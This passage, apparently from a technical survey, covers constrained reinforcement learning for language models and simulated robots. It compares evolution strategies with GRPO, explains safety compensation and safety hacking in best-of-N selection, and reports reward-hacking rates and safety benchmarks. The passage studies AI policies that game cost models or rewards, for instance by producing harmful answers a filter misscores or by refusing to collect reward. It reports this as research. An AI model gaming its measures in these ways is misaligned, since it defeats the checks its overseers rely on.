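In April 2026, Hoy, Wang and Pan published a broader comparison, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), one after another, with 200 training examples per task and no KL penalty for GRPO. After each stage, they measured how much it had changed the model's answers on all four tasks. The table gives the median KL divergence over three seeds for the first two stages.

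| Tested on | Countdown stage, evolution strategy | Countdown stage, GRPO | Mathematics stage, evolution strategy | Mathematics stage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.200 | 0.381 | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| Chemistry | 0.137 | 0.012 | 0.313 | 0.010 |
| BoolQ | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.170 | 0.010 |

Training on Countdown with the evolution strategy changed the model's Countdown answers less than training with GRPO did, which agrees with the short-answer experiment. But it changed the answers on every other task more than GRPO did. The difference was even larger in the mathematics stage.

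Later stages were less consistent. In one seed, training on chemistry with GRPO shifted the BoolQ answers by 4.43, far more than any median in the table. Over the whole sequence, the average change on other tasks was 0.53 times the change on the trained task for the evolution strategy and 0.23 times for GRPO. The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.41 and 0.11, so the difference could be due to chance.

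The effect on abilities was also mixed. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. During training on the three later tasks, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5 to 64.9 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose slightly from 69.2 to 70.5 with GRPO.

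### How low divergence and large drift can coexist

Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. Most directions in a model's weight space have almost no effect on the trained task. The copies' scores carry no information about these directions, so the weighted average of the noise should be zero along them. With only 30 copies it is not exactly zero, and each update leaves a small random movement. These movements accumulate because nothing in the reward pulls them back. If every direction behaved this way, the expected squared distance from the starting weights after T updates would be

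α²Td/N

where d is the number of weights. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the formula predicts a distance of 86.6 after 100 updates and 173.2 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO follows a gradient, which is close to zero in the directions that don't affect the task, and it had moved only 1.0 and 1.8.

KL divergence depends on how much moving the weights changes the model's answers, not on how far the weights move. For small changes, it is roughly half the sum, over all directions, of the squared movement times the answers' sensitivity in that direction. For example, a model with two weights might have answers with a sensitivity of 1 to the first weight and 0 to the second on the trained task, and sensitivities of 0 and 0.01 on another task.

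| Change in the weights | Distance moved | KL on the trained task | KL on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| (0.1, 10) | 10 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Both changes have the same effect on the trained task, although the second is 100 times as long. A test that measures divergence only on that task can't distinguish them. Qiu and colleagues measured divergence on simple questions much like the training prompts, so their low figures are compatible with large changes elsewhere.

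The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long a model can safely drift. Hoy and colleagues set α to half of σ, so after 4N updates, or 120 updates with 30 copies, the model's typical distance from its starting point equals the size of the noise added to a single copy. This may help explain why performance on earlier tasks stayed fairly stable in their experiments with 100 updates per task but fell sharply with 300.

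### Whether large drift must cause forgetting

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, found that some of the losses were temporary. Several of them also wrote *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. When the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 updates and then returned to its original level. Training with GRPO on logic problems also caused forgetting, considerably reducing accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Across several models and tasks, the median change in earlier abilities was −2.5 points for the evolution strategy and +0.3 for GRPO.

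A random walk would sometimes produce a recovery, since it can move back towards a good region as well as away from one. The recovery gives a developer little assurance, because the result depends on when training stops.

The random-walk formula predicts that larger populations should reduce the drift, and Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with three runs per setting. Average accuracy on the other tasks fell by 5.2 points with 30 copies and by 0.6 with 128, and rose by 0.3 with 256. The standard deviation at 30 copies was 4.7 points, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Countdown accuracy improved by 45 to 49 points in every case.

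Larger populations take more computing time, so the researchers also added a pull towards the starting weights, called Anchored Weight Decay. If each update removed 1 per cent of the distance from the start, a pure random walk would stop spreading at about the distance it would reach in 50 updates without the pull. They report that the pull kept earlier abilities about as stable as a large population did, without reducing accuracy on the trained task.

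In August, Ba and colleagues questioned whether large drift has to cause forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on harder mathematics. The evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. They then reset the weights that had changed least to their original values. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had undone a very large share of the changes, so most of the movement had contributed little to learning.

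They conclude that the evolution strategy preserved other abilities better than GRPO did, but this depends on how many attempts a model gets. For the three GSM8K models, average single-attempt accuracy on the five other tasks changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points with the evolution strategy, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 points with GRPO. The evolution strategy did better when a model got 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. This is a useful measure of the range of solutions a model can find, but it doesn't reflect how most users work, since they ask a question only once.

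Ba and colleagues attribute the January result to overfitting on a small training set. That may be part of the cause, but Schweighofer and colleagues also used 200 examples and nearly eliminated the average loss by enlarging the population. The random walk explains that result more easily. Large drift therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting, but it makes the outcome depend on which directions the weights happen to move in. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) supports the idea that direction matters. Its method keeps fine-tuning away from the strongest directions in each weight matrix, and the resulting models diverged from the original two to four times less than models trained the standard way.

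### Constraints nobody wrote down

In these experiments, staying correct and keeping earlier abilities were both unstated constraints. The evolution strategy was better than unpenalised GRPO at avoiding nonsense, but usually worse at preserving abilities outside the training task, so it can't be called generally better or worse at respecting unstated constraints.

Two effects may explain the difference. Averaging over many copies protects a requirement if breaking it takes a precise setting of the weights, while the random walk endangers any requirement that the reward is unaffected by. Neither effect depends on whether the requirement is being met.

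With an explicit limit, training monitors the constrained quantity and adjusts when it passes the limit. In the study by Abdi and colleagues, HellaSwag accuracy fell while the Countdown score, which was being optimised, stayed flat, so the decline was not visible in that score. A developer could have made the requirement explicit without changing the optimizer, by testing HellaSwag during training and stopping when accuracy fell by more than, say, two points.

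GRPO's KL penalty is a partial step in this direction, since it discourages every change in the model's answers on the training prompts. Penalty coefficients of 0.0167 and above prevented nonsense in the short-answer test, but Qiu and colleagues had to search for them. The evolution strategy didn't need this search in that test, although the forgetting studies show that its population size and number of updates must be chosen with similar care.

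### Evolution strategies with an explicit limit

As of December 2026, no published study appears to train a language model's weights with an evolution strategy under an explicit limit on a measured harm. Anchored Weight Decay comes closest, but it penalises distance from the starting weights and sets no such limit.

*LCO* (2026) applies evolutionary search with safety constraints to a language model's answers, without changing its weights. The model writes several candidate answers, then combines and rewrites them. Another model ranks the results for effectiveness and safety, and the system stops if every candidate breaks the constraints.

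*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) trains the weights under an explicit limit, but it uses gradients. Let g be the amount by which the constraint is exceeded, which is negative when there is slack. The method changes the ordinary training step as little as possible while keeping the rate of increase of g at or below −κg, where the developer chooses κ. For example, with κ = 0.5 and g = −0.2, g may rise at a rate of up to 0.1. It may not rise once it reaches the limit, and it must fall if it is beyond the limit.

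An evolution strategy could easily include a limit, because a developer could score each copy's answers for cost as well as reward. The developer could standardise the two scores separately and weight the cost with a learned multiplier, as Constrained GRPO does, or rank copies that meet the limit above those that don't. But the limit would restrain the weights only in directions that affect answers to the prompts used to measure cost. The weights would continue their random walk in all other directions, so the prompts would have to cover whatever the developer wanted to protect.

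## Meeting the measured constraint without meeting the intended one

Constraint gaming means satisfying a constraint as measured while defeating its purpose. It is possible because a cost limit protects only what the cost measures. An oscillating multiplier or an inaccurate projection can leave a policy over the written limit, and this shows up in the measured cost. Constraint gaming doesn't show up there, because training has correctly solved the problem as written. The term doesn't imply that the system intends to cheat.

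Suppose the delivery robot's location sensor doesn't work in one corner of the restricted zone, and a third route cuts through that corner. The route has a reward of 1, a measured cost of 0 and a true cost of 1. The policy that scores best on the measured values takes this route every time, so the measured violation rate is zero even though every trip enters the zone.

A system can meet the measured constraint but not the intended one when averaging lets safe behaviour offset unsafe behaviour, when a learned cost model makes errors, or when conditions in use differ from those in training.

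### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Safe RLHF gives harmless answers negative costs and limits the average cost, so a very harmless answer can offset a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

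A training experiment also produced the problem. It started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make the model safer, because it already met that constraint. Training under a constraint on every answer reduced the number of unsafe answers. Results were consistent when training started from models with average costs above zero or close to zero.

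Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each answer's cost C with the rectified cost max(0, C). A safe answer then counts as zero, however harmless it is. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample answers to a batch of prompts, and score each for reward and cost.
2. Train on the reward alone for answers with a cost of zero or less.
3. For the other answers, train on the reward minus λ times the cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on the same scale.
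4. Raise λ in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost, up to a cap.

Because λ never falls, it isn't a Lagrange multiplier and can't oscillate. But every unsafe answer raises it, so in a long training run it will probably reach the cap and then act as a fixed penalty. RePO's constraint is also stricter than Safe RLHF's, because it limits every answer instead of the average.

The table compares the two methods on two language models.

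| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

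With Safe RLHF, the smaller model's average cost was well below zero, but the same cost model still rated almost a quarter of its answers unsafe. RePO reduced that share to under a tenth. It also slightly raised the average helpfulness score for both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it, so RePO's safety gain didn't come simply from refusing more often.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of rectification, which they regard as the main difference between the methods. However, RePO's weight on cost also can't fall, and RePO lowered the average cost further in both models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from penalizing cost more heavily.

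GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did. The gap was about 20 percentage points for the models before Safe RLHF, and it grew to 39 points for Alpaca afterwards. The wider gap would fit a policy that had learned to exploit the cost model, but the two evaluations used partly different prompts, so the evidence is not conclusive.

Constrained GRPO also prevents offsetting by using indicator costs, which are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The table applies three measures to made-up pairs of answers.

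| Costs of the two answers | Average cost | Average rectified cost | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 and +5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| −10 and +50 | 20 | 25 | 50% |
| +0.1 and +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

Indicator costs ignore severity, so scores of +5 and +50 count the same. If the limit allows 5 per cent of answers to be unsafe, the constraint does nothing to keep those answers mild. The rectified cost reflects severity, but with any limit above zero, a policy can still offset a severe violation with fewer mild ones. A developer could combine a limit on the share of unsafe answers with a much tighter limit on severe violations.

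### How training finds the cost model's errors

Every learned cost model gives some harmful answers a low score. Training favours high-reward answers among those with a low measured cost, and it can favour these harmful answers because helping with a harmful request may earn more reward than refusing it. The trained policy can therefore produce such answers often, even if the cost model rarely misscores an answer.

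Meeting the measured constraint without meeting the intended one is the cost-model version of reward-model over-optimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, which happens when the training data are too narrow. Training on more prompts can reduce overfitting, but it doesn't correct a cost model that gives the wrong score.

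Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied this effect without any training. Their system puts the constraint before the objective, as Deb's rules for population search do. It samples N answers to a prompt, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

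Suppose a share ε of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and earn a higher reward than any safe answer. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then

1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε = 0.01, this probability is 1 per cent for a single answer, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 500. The filter's average accuracy doesn't reveal this risk, because the outcome depends on which answers earn the highest rewards. If the best safe answers score higher than the best unsafe ones, a larger N makes safety hacking less likely.

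Both patterns appeared in their experiment with language models. They sampled 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harm, filtered them with the Llama Guard classifier, and used a separate HarmBench classifier as a proxy for true safety. With the Safe RLHF reward model, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1 per cent at N = 1 to 13.4 per cent at N = 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8 per cent.

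The answers, filter and safety labels were the same with both reward models, so the ranking explains the difference. At N = 256, every answer that passed the filter was unsafe in 1.6 per cent of cases. In a further 11.7 per cent of cases with the first reward model and 5.3 per cent with Skywork, safe answers were available but an unsafe one scored higher than all of them.

This problem differs from the selection noise in population search, where a candidate that passed one test by luck will probably do worse on a second. A filter that wrongly approves an answer will approve it again, so a developer needs a different measure of safety to find the error.

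Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage if the system doesn't concentrate too heavily on a few answers. When a share κ of the approved answers is unsafe, the unsafe share among the returned ones is at most

κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

Here C measures concentration. It is 1 if every approved answer keeps its relative probability, and 2 if the system chooses from only half of them, with their relative probabilities unchanged. With κ = 0.02 and C = 2, the bound is 16 per cent for any N. This is a worst case, but it shows how much moderate selection can amplify a 2 per cent error.

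Limiting concentration doesn't remove the unsafe answers that the filter approved, and it can also prevent a good reward model from avoiding them. With Skywork at N = 256, the team's method for limiting concentration returned unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for ordinary selection. The researchers suggest that systems which repeatedly steer their search towards high scores may amplify filter errors more, but the experiments don't establish this.

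A related bias occurs during reinforcement learning even if the cost measurements are correct. Many methods use a critic to estimate future cost, and its estimates contain random errors. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.03 too high or too low. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.085, so choosing the action with the lower estimate makes the cost seem smaller than it is.

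Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared critics' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently underestimated cost in several simulated tasks, both with Constrained Policy Optimization and with PID multipliers. Unlike an error in the cost model, this underestimation shows up in the measured cost of later episodes.

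Their remedy stores recently visited unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It adjusts this cost according to the critic's estimated error. They report significantly fewer violations with similar reward. The extra cost can help only near hazards that the original cost function has already identified.

Cost models can also flag safe answers as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model did this to most of their safe test answers. A policy can satisfy such a model by refusing harmless requests, but this reduces its usefulness, which the constraint was never intended to restrict.

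### Whether constraints hold on new data

In theory, a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data can also satisfy it on new data from the same source. *CG4AI* (2026) summarises Chamon and Ribeiro's result that any class of models that can learn a task from enough examples can also learn it under constraints. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) bounds the gap between training and new data. The bound depends on the number of examples, the model's flexibility, how sharply the losses respond to changes in the model, and the size of the Lagrange multipliers.

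The multipliers equal the slope of the reward-cost frontier. That slope is generally steeper at tighter limits, so the bound is weaker where safety requirements are strictest.

Constrained GRPO met its correctness limits on training problems but fell short of them on test problems. Ramirez and colleagues say that constraints don't always generalise well enough, and that few methods address this directly.

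The gap between the measured constraint and the intended one can widen when the source of the data changes. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients with diabetes. Patients differed in insulin sensitivity and other traits that the system couldn't observe. Policies that met their constraints on the training patients often broke safety requirements on new patients. This happened across three types of diabetes treatment, three age groups and several families of algorithm, including learned multipliers and Constrained Policy Optimization.

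Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a filter that checks the policy's actions during use. It pairs each of the policy's most probable insulin doses with every available meal option and predicts the patient's blood glucose. If a combination seems likely to take glucose outside a safe range, the shield makes that recommendation less probable. The prediction model adapts to each patient using recent data.

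The shield raised the time that patients spent in the target range by 13 to 14 per cent for the stronger algorithms. It didn't change the policies, so it has to remain in place. It also depends on the accuracy of its predictions. The shield skips its predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there caused repeated unnecessary corrections. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

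Methods that leave a language model's weights unchanged have the same problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calculates one multiplier from a small calibration set of prompts, then uses it to score answers to new prompts. According to the paper, the multiplier may be unsuitable if the new prompts differ from the calibration set. If harmful requests are more common in use, for example, the average cost could exceed the limit.

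### High-confidence constraints

The 2025 method of Chittepu and colleagues returns a model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, measured on held-out prompts, is within the limit. To make success more likely, training uses a stricter constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

K accounts for the number of prompts in both the training batch and the final test. The researchers make K larger than an ordinary confidence interval requires, because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data and can select one that looks safe but isn't.

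If the developer chooses a 10 per cent risk, the procedure has at most a 10 per cent chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. Even so, fewer than nine in ten of the returned models may comply. If training always produced unsafe models, the test would reject at least nine-tenths of them, but every model it returned would be unsafe.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

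- **Independent prompts.** The test prompts must be independent samples from the distribution that the model will meet in use. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken as users' prompts change.
- **A roughly normal average.** Large samples usually make this reasonable, but rare extreme costs can undermine it. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a test of 4,000 answers has a 67 per cent chance of containing none.
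- **A valid cost model.** The guarantee covers the average score from the learned cost model. Safe answers can still offset unsafe ones, and answers that the model underrates still pass.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a developer tests five unsafe models, each with up to a 10 per cent chance of passing, and uses new prompts each time, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 41 per cent.

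In 30 trials with a 10 per cent risk, the high-confidence method never returned an unsafe model. At 95 per cent confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Every trained model also passed the final test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In a separate comparison with five cost limits, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The researchers ran each case only once.

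### Distributional constraints

A model can have a low average cost and still give some high-cost answers, so a later method constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It sorts the answers of the tuned model and the reference model by cost and compares them rank by rank. Ideally, the tuned model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any rank, which is called first-order stochastic dominance.

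The constraint RAD uses in training is weaker. It averages the reductions in cost over all ranks, counting a rank where cost has risen as zero, and requires that average to reach a threshold. Suppose every reference answer has a cost of 0, half of the tuned model's answers have a cost of −22, and the other half have a cost of +20. The measured improvement is 11, which meets a threshold of 10, but half of the answers are much worse and the average cost has fallen by only 1.

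This gap is explicit in the paper's guarantee that risk falls by at least the threshold minus the total increase at the ranks that got worse. The guaranteed reduction therefore equals the full threshold only if no rank gets worse. The researchers say these increases typically approach zero by the end of training.

RAD can also give more weight to the most harmful answers. One version uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst share of the answers. In the example above, the measured improvement over the worst half would be zero, and the model would fail.

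The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several weightings, using three random seeds for each. The table first shows the share of answers that were safe according to the cost model used in training. It then shows the results of comparisons with Safe RLHF on unseen HarmBench prompts, in which GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was less harmful.

| Method | Safe answers | Wins | Ties | Losses |
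|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

Comparing distributions didn't help much by itself, since the version with equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF. The versions that emphasised the worst answers did better, although their win rates varied by about 6 to 8 percentage points between seeds. By the reward model's scores, the CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the version with exponential weights was about as helpful.

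The HarmBench comparison is the more useful check because it changed both the prompts and the judge. New prompts scored by the original cost model can show whether a policy has overfitted its training prompts, but they can't reveal harms that the cost model underrates. To find those harms, a developer needs human judgements or an independent classifier, and has to keep them out of training so that the policy doesn't learn to exploit them too.

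### Whether the optimizer changes the risk

None of the five families of optimizer can correct for the robot's broken sensor. The sensor records no cost on the third route, so a penalty subtracts nothing, a learned multiplier falls to zero, and projection has no violation to correct. A lexicographic order puts the route first because it has the lowest possible measured cost and the highest reward, and a population search gives the top rank to any candidate that uses it. The cost measure determines which policy looks best, so changing the optimizer can't make the intended policy rank first.

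The optimizer could still affect how much a smaller measurement error matters. Suppose the sensor misses a third of the robot's trips through the zone at random. A multiplier, projection or thresholded order that reaches a measured rate of 0.10 then produces a true rate of 0.15. A weighted sum or a strict lexicographic order keeps reducing measured cost below the limit, which may leave a margin. But it also optimizes harder against the cost measure, which in a language model could lead to needless refusals.

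Population methods could also differ because they average over nearby models. That averaging may have kept an evolution strategy from producing short nonsense answers, but it wouldn't protect against an exploit that all the nearby models share, such as always refusing. These differences between families are inferred from how the methods work, and researchers don't appear to have tested all five on the same flawed cost measure.

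The measurements point mainly to problems that the optimizer families share. Gao and colleagues found underestimated costs with both projection and learned multipliers, and Kwon and colleagues found poor generalisation across eight algorithms. In the safety-hacking experiment, changing only the reward model reversed the trend, so the quality of the reward can matter as well as the quality of the cost.

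Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied both the measure and the training algorithm, although they studied rewards without cost limits. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones, and a stronger model judged which outputs gamed the reward. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. With a 2-billion-parameter model, 42.6 per cent of outputs gamed it. A reward that compared answers with a reference answer reduced the rate to 25.5 per cent.

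A better measure reduced reward gaming at every model size, and larger models gamed the reward less. At 32 billion parameters, the better measure lowered the rate of gaming from 18.3 to 11.9 per cent. But adding a crude keyword test for visual evidence raised the smallest model's rate to 27.7 per cent.

The researchers compared algorithms under a deliberately extreme reward, which gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. GRPO had gaming rates of 48 to 53 per cent across model sizes. RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers, had rates of 67 to 68 per cent. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2 per cent in the smallest model to 45.5 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter model.

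The choice of algorithm therefore changed the result by up to about 20 points, roughly as much as the better reward did on the smallest model. But GRPO learned this reward most slowly, so some of its advantage might disappear with longer training. All three algorithms are policy-gradient methods, and none enforces a limit, so the experiment doesn't show that one family of constrained optimizer is safer than another.

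A constraint can protect the intended goal when its relationship to that goal is known. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a small simulated cleaning task in which the measured reward deliberately differs from the true objective. The paper derives an identity for this task showing that a hard cap on cost guarantees a bound on true performance. Its method uses a fixed penalty weight instead of a hard cap, and it leaves hard-constrained training to future work. The bound depends on the identity, and developers have no equivalent identity for the harmfulness of a language model's answers.

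## Comparisons of the methods on the same tasks

Researchers who introduce a constrained training method usually test it against a few older ones on tasks they choose. Benchmarks give a fairer comparison because they run many methods on the same tasks with the same limit on constraint violations. Most benchmarks use simulated robots and cover only penalty, multiplier and projection methods.

### Safety Gym

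In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested three constrained methods on the 18 Safety Gym tasks that have constraints. In each task, one of three simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, which were sparse in some tasks and dense in others. The limit allowed unsafe interactions on 25 of the 1,000 steps in each episode, or 2.5 per cent.

The researchers compared three constrained methods with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian use a learned multiplier and are built on PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) respectively. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) solves a small constrained problem at each update. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 33 per cent of PPO's reward, and its excess over the cost limit was 1.8 per cent of PPO's. The figures for PPO-Lagrangian were 24 and 2.6 per cent. CPO earned 78 per cent of PPO's reward,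 but its excess was 59 per cent of PPO's. CPO also incurred about two and a half times as much cost during training as the multiplier methods.

Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it. By that standard, the multiplier methods did better than CPO, though they earned less than half its reward. This contradicted the original CPO experiments, even though Joshua Achiam, who had introduced CPO, was one of the three authors. They blamed CPO's approximation errors, but they left out the learned safety margin that had almost completely made up for those errors in the original work, so their test may understate what CPO can do.

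No method did well with the four-legged robot. PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward, and CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. The researchers tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warned that the results don't show the best any of them could achieve.

### What Safety-Gymnasium changed

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests eight constrained methods on a larger set of tasks, again with a limit of 25. The main results cover 20 navigation tasks and six tasks in which a robot must move fast without breaking a speed limit.

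In the 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit 14 times and CPO eight times, while CPO earned almost twice as much reward on average. This resembles the Safety Gym result. But TRPO-Lagrangian also met the limit only eight times, and its average reward was almost the same as CPO's. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are both built on TRPO, so some of the apparent difference between multipliers and projection may come from the underlying algorithm. However, CPO's average excess over all 20 tasks was larger, at 57 per cent of the limit compared with 35 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian.

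CPO met the limit in all six speed-limit tasks, and so did PCPO, which projects the policy after each reward step. PPO-Lagrangian failed to meet it in one task and TRPO-Lagrangian in two. These tasks involve much less randomness than the navigation tasks, where the layout changes between episodes. Safety Gym had only navigation tasks, so its results for CPO don't extend to all kinds of control.

Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung more widely around the limit during training than CPO's did. Adding PID control to the Lagrange multiplier made large violations less frequent. On business operations planning problems, *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) found that TRPO-Lagrangian was the strongest method overall.

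### CSPO's constraint-sensitive update

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon designed Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) to bring a policy back within the limit faster than a multiplier can. They explain in *CSPO* that the correction a policy needs depends on how far it exceeds the limit and on how steeply its cost changes.

Suppose a policy's cost is 4 above the limit. If moving the parameters by one unit lowers the cost by 2, the limit is about 2 units away, but if the same move lowers the cost by only 0.5, the limit is about 8 units away. An ordinary quadratic penalty with weight c pushes the parameters further when the limit is closer, by 8c in the first case and 2c in the second, because its push is proportional to the slope.

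CSPO divides by the square of the slope to correct this. Its total weight on cost is

λ + α·max(0, J_C − d) / ‖b‖²

where λ is an ordinary learned multiplier, b is the gradient of the cost, and α is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. In the example, the extra term pushes by 2α in the steep case and 8α in the flat one, in proportion to the distance. It is zero when the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change the solution of the constrained problem. Where the cost is almost flat, however, the divisor is close to zero and noise in the gradient could produce an enormous weight. The researchers therefore cap and smooth the divisor's effect.

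### Penalties, multipliers and projection under one limit

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25 and five seeds. They ran all of them in OmniSafe, a shared software library. Several of the methods are new here:

- APPO combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty, as the augmented Lagrangian does.
- EPO uses a separate neural network to set the penalty.
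- C-TRPO reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies.
- FOCOPS and CUP find an improved policy that meets the constraint, then project it onto those the network can represent.

The table gives results for PointGoal, a navigation task, and Ant, a speed-limit task. Final cost and reward come from the last 100 of 500 training epochs. "Violations" is the number of epochs after the first 30 per cent of training in which average cost exceeded the limit. A dash marks a missing figure.

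| Method | Type | PointGoal, limit 25: final cost | Reward | Violations | Ant, limit 25: final cost | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 22.0 | 21.8 | 112 | 24.3 | 3,134 | 122 |
| PPO with PID | Multiplier | 25.1 | 6.4 | 144 | 25.3 | 3,190 | 135 |
| APPO | Multiplier and penalty | 24.3 | 23.1 | 116 | 24.5 | 2,961 | 139 |
| CSPO | Multiplier and penalty | 23.7 | 23.8 | 66 | 24.5 | 3,232 | 123 |
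| IPO | Barrier | 27.5 | 23.4 | – | 26.6 | 3,124 | – |
| EPO | Penalty | 24.6 | 20.2 | – | 13.9 | 2,755 | – |
| CPO | Constrained step | 26.9 | 22.6 | – | 19.6 | 3,056 | – |
| PCPO | Projection | 27.1 | 19.8 | – | 18.5 | 1,729 | – |
| C-TRPO | Constrained step | 24.8 | 19.3 | – | 18.0 | 3,043 | – |
| FOCOPS | Projection | 30.8 | 15.6 | 215 | – | – | 150 |
| CUP | Projection | – | – | 98 | 26.6 | 2,840 | 125 |

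CPO and PCPO exceeded the limit on PointGoal but finished well below it on Ant, the same split that Ji and colleagues found. C-TRPO met the limit in all five speed-limit tasks but only one of the four navigation tasks.

Penalty methods differed from each other as much as from the other families. IPO's barrier is meant to keep a policy within the limit, but IPO finished over the limit in eight of the nine tasks, possibly because the barrier is undefined once the policy exceeds it. EPO finished within the limit in eight of the nine, often far below it and with less reward. P3O, the rectified penalty method of Zhang, Shen and colleagues, finished at a cost of 24.4 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and earned twice as much reward there as PPO-Lagrangian.

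CSPO met the limit in every task. In the navigation tasks it earned more reward than any other method that met the limit, but its lead over APPO on PointGoal was small enough to be due to chance. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, FOCOPS earned 2,871 and CSPO earned 2,008, both within the limit.

Of the six methods with violation counts, CSPO had the fewest violations in five tasks. On Ant, it had about as many as PPO-Lagrangian, but it took about 5 epochs to get back within the limit each time, while PPO-Lagrangian took 14. CSPO must therefore have crossed the limit more often, for shorter periods. On Humanoid, CUP exceeded the limit in 36 epochs, compared with 101 for CSPO.

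The researchers didn't give counts for CPO, PCPO, C-TRPO or the penalty methods, so their study can't show which family is safest during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that benchmarks usually have this gap because they compare only the final policy's reward and cost.

### Lexicographic methods and population searches

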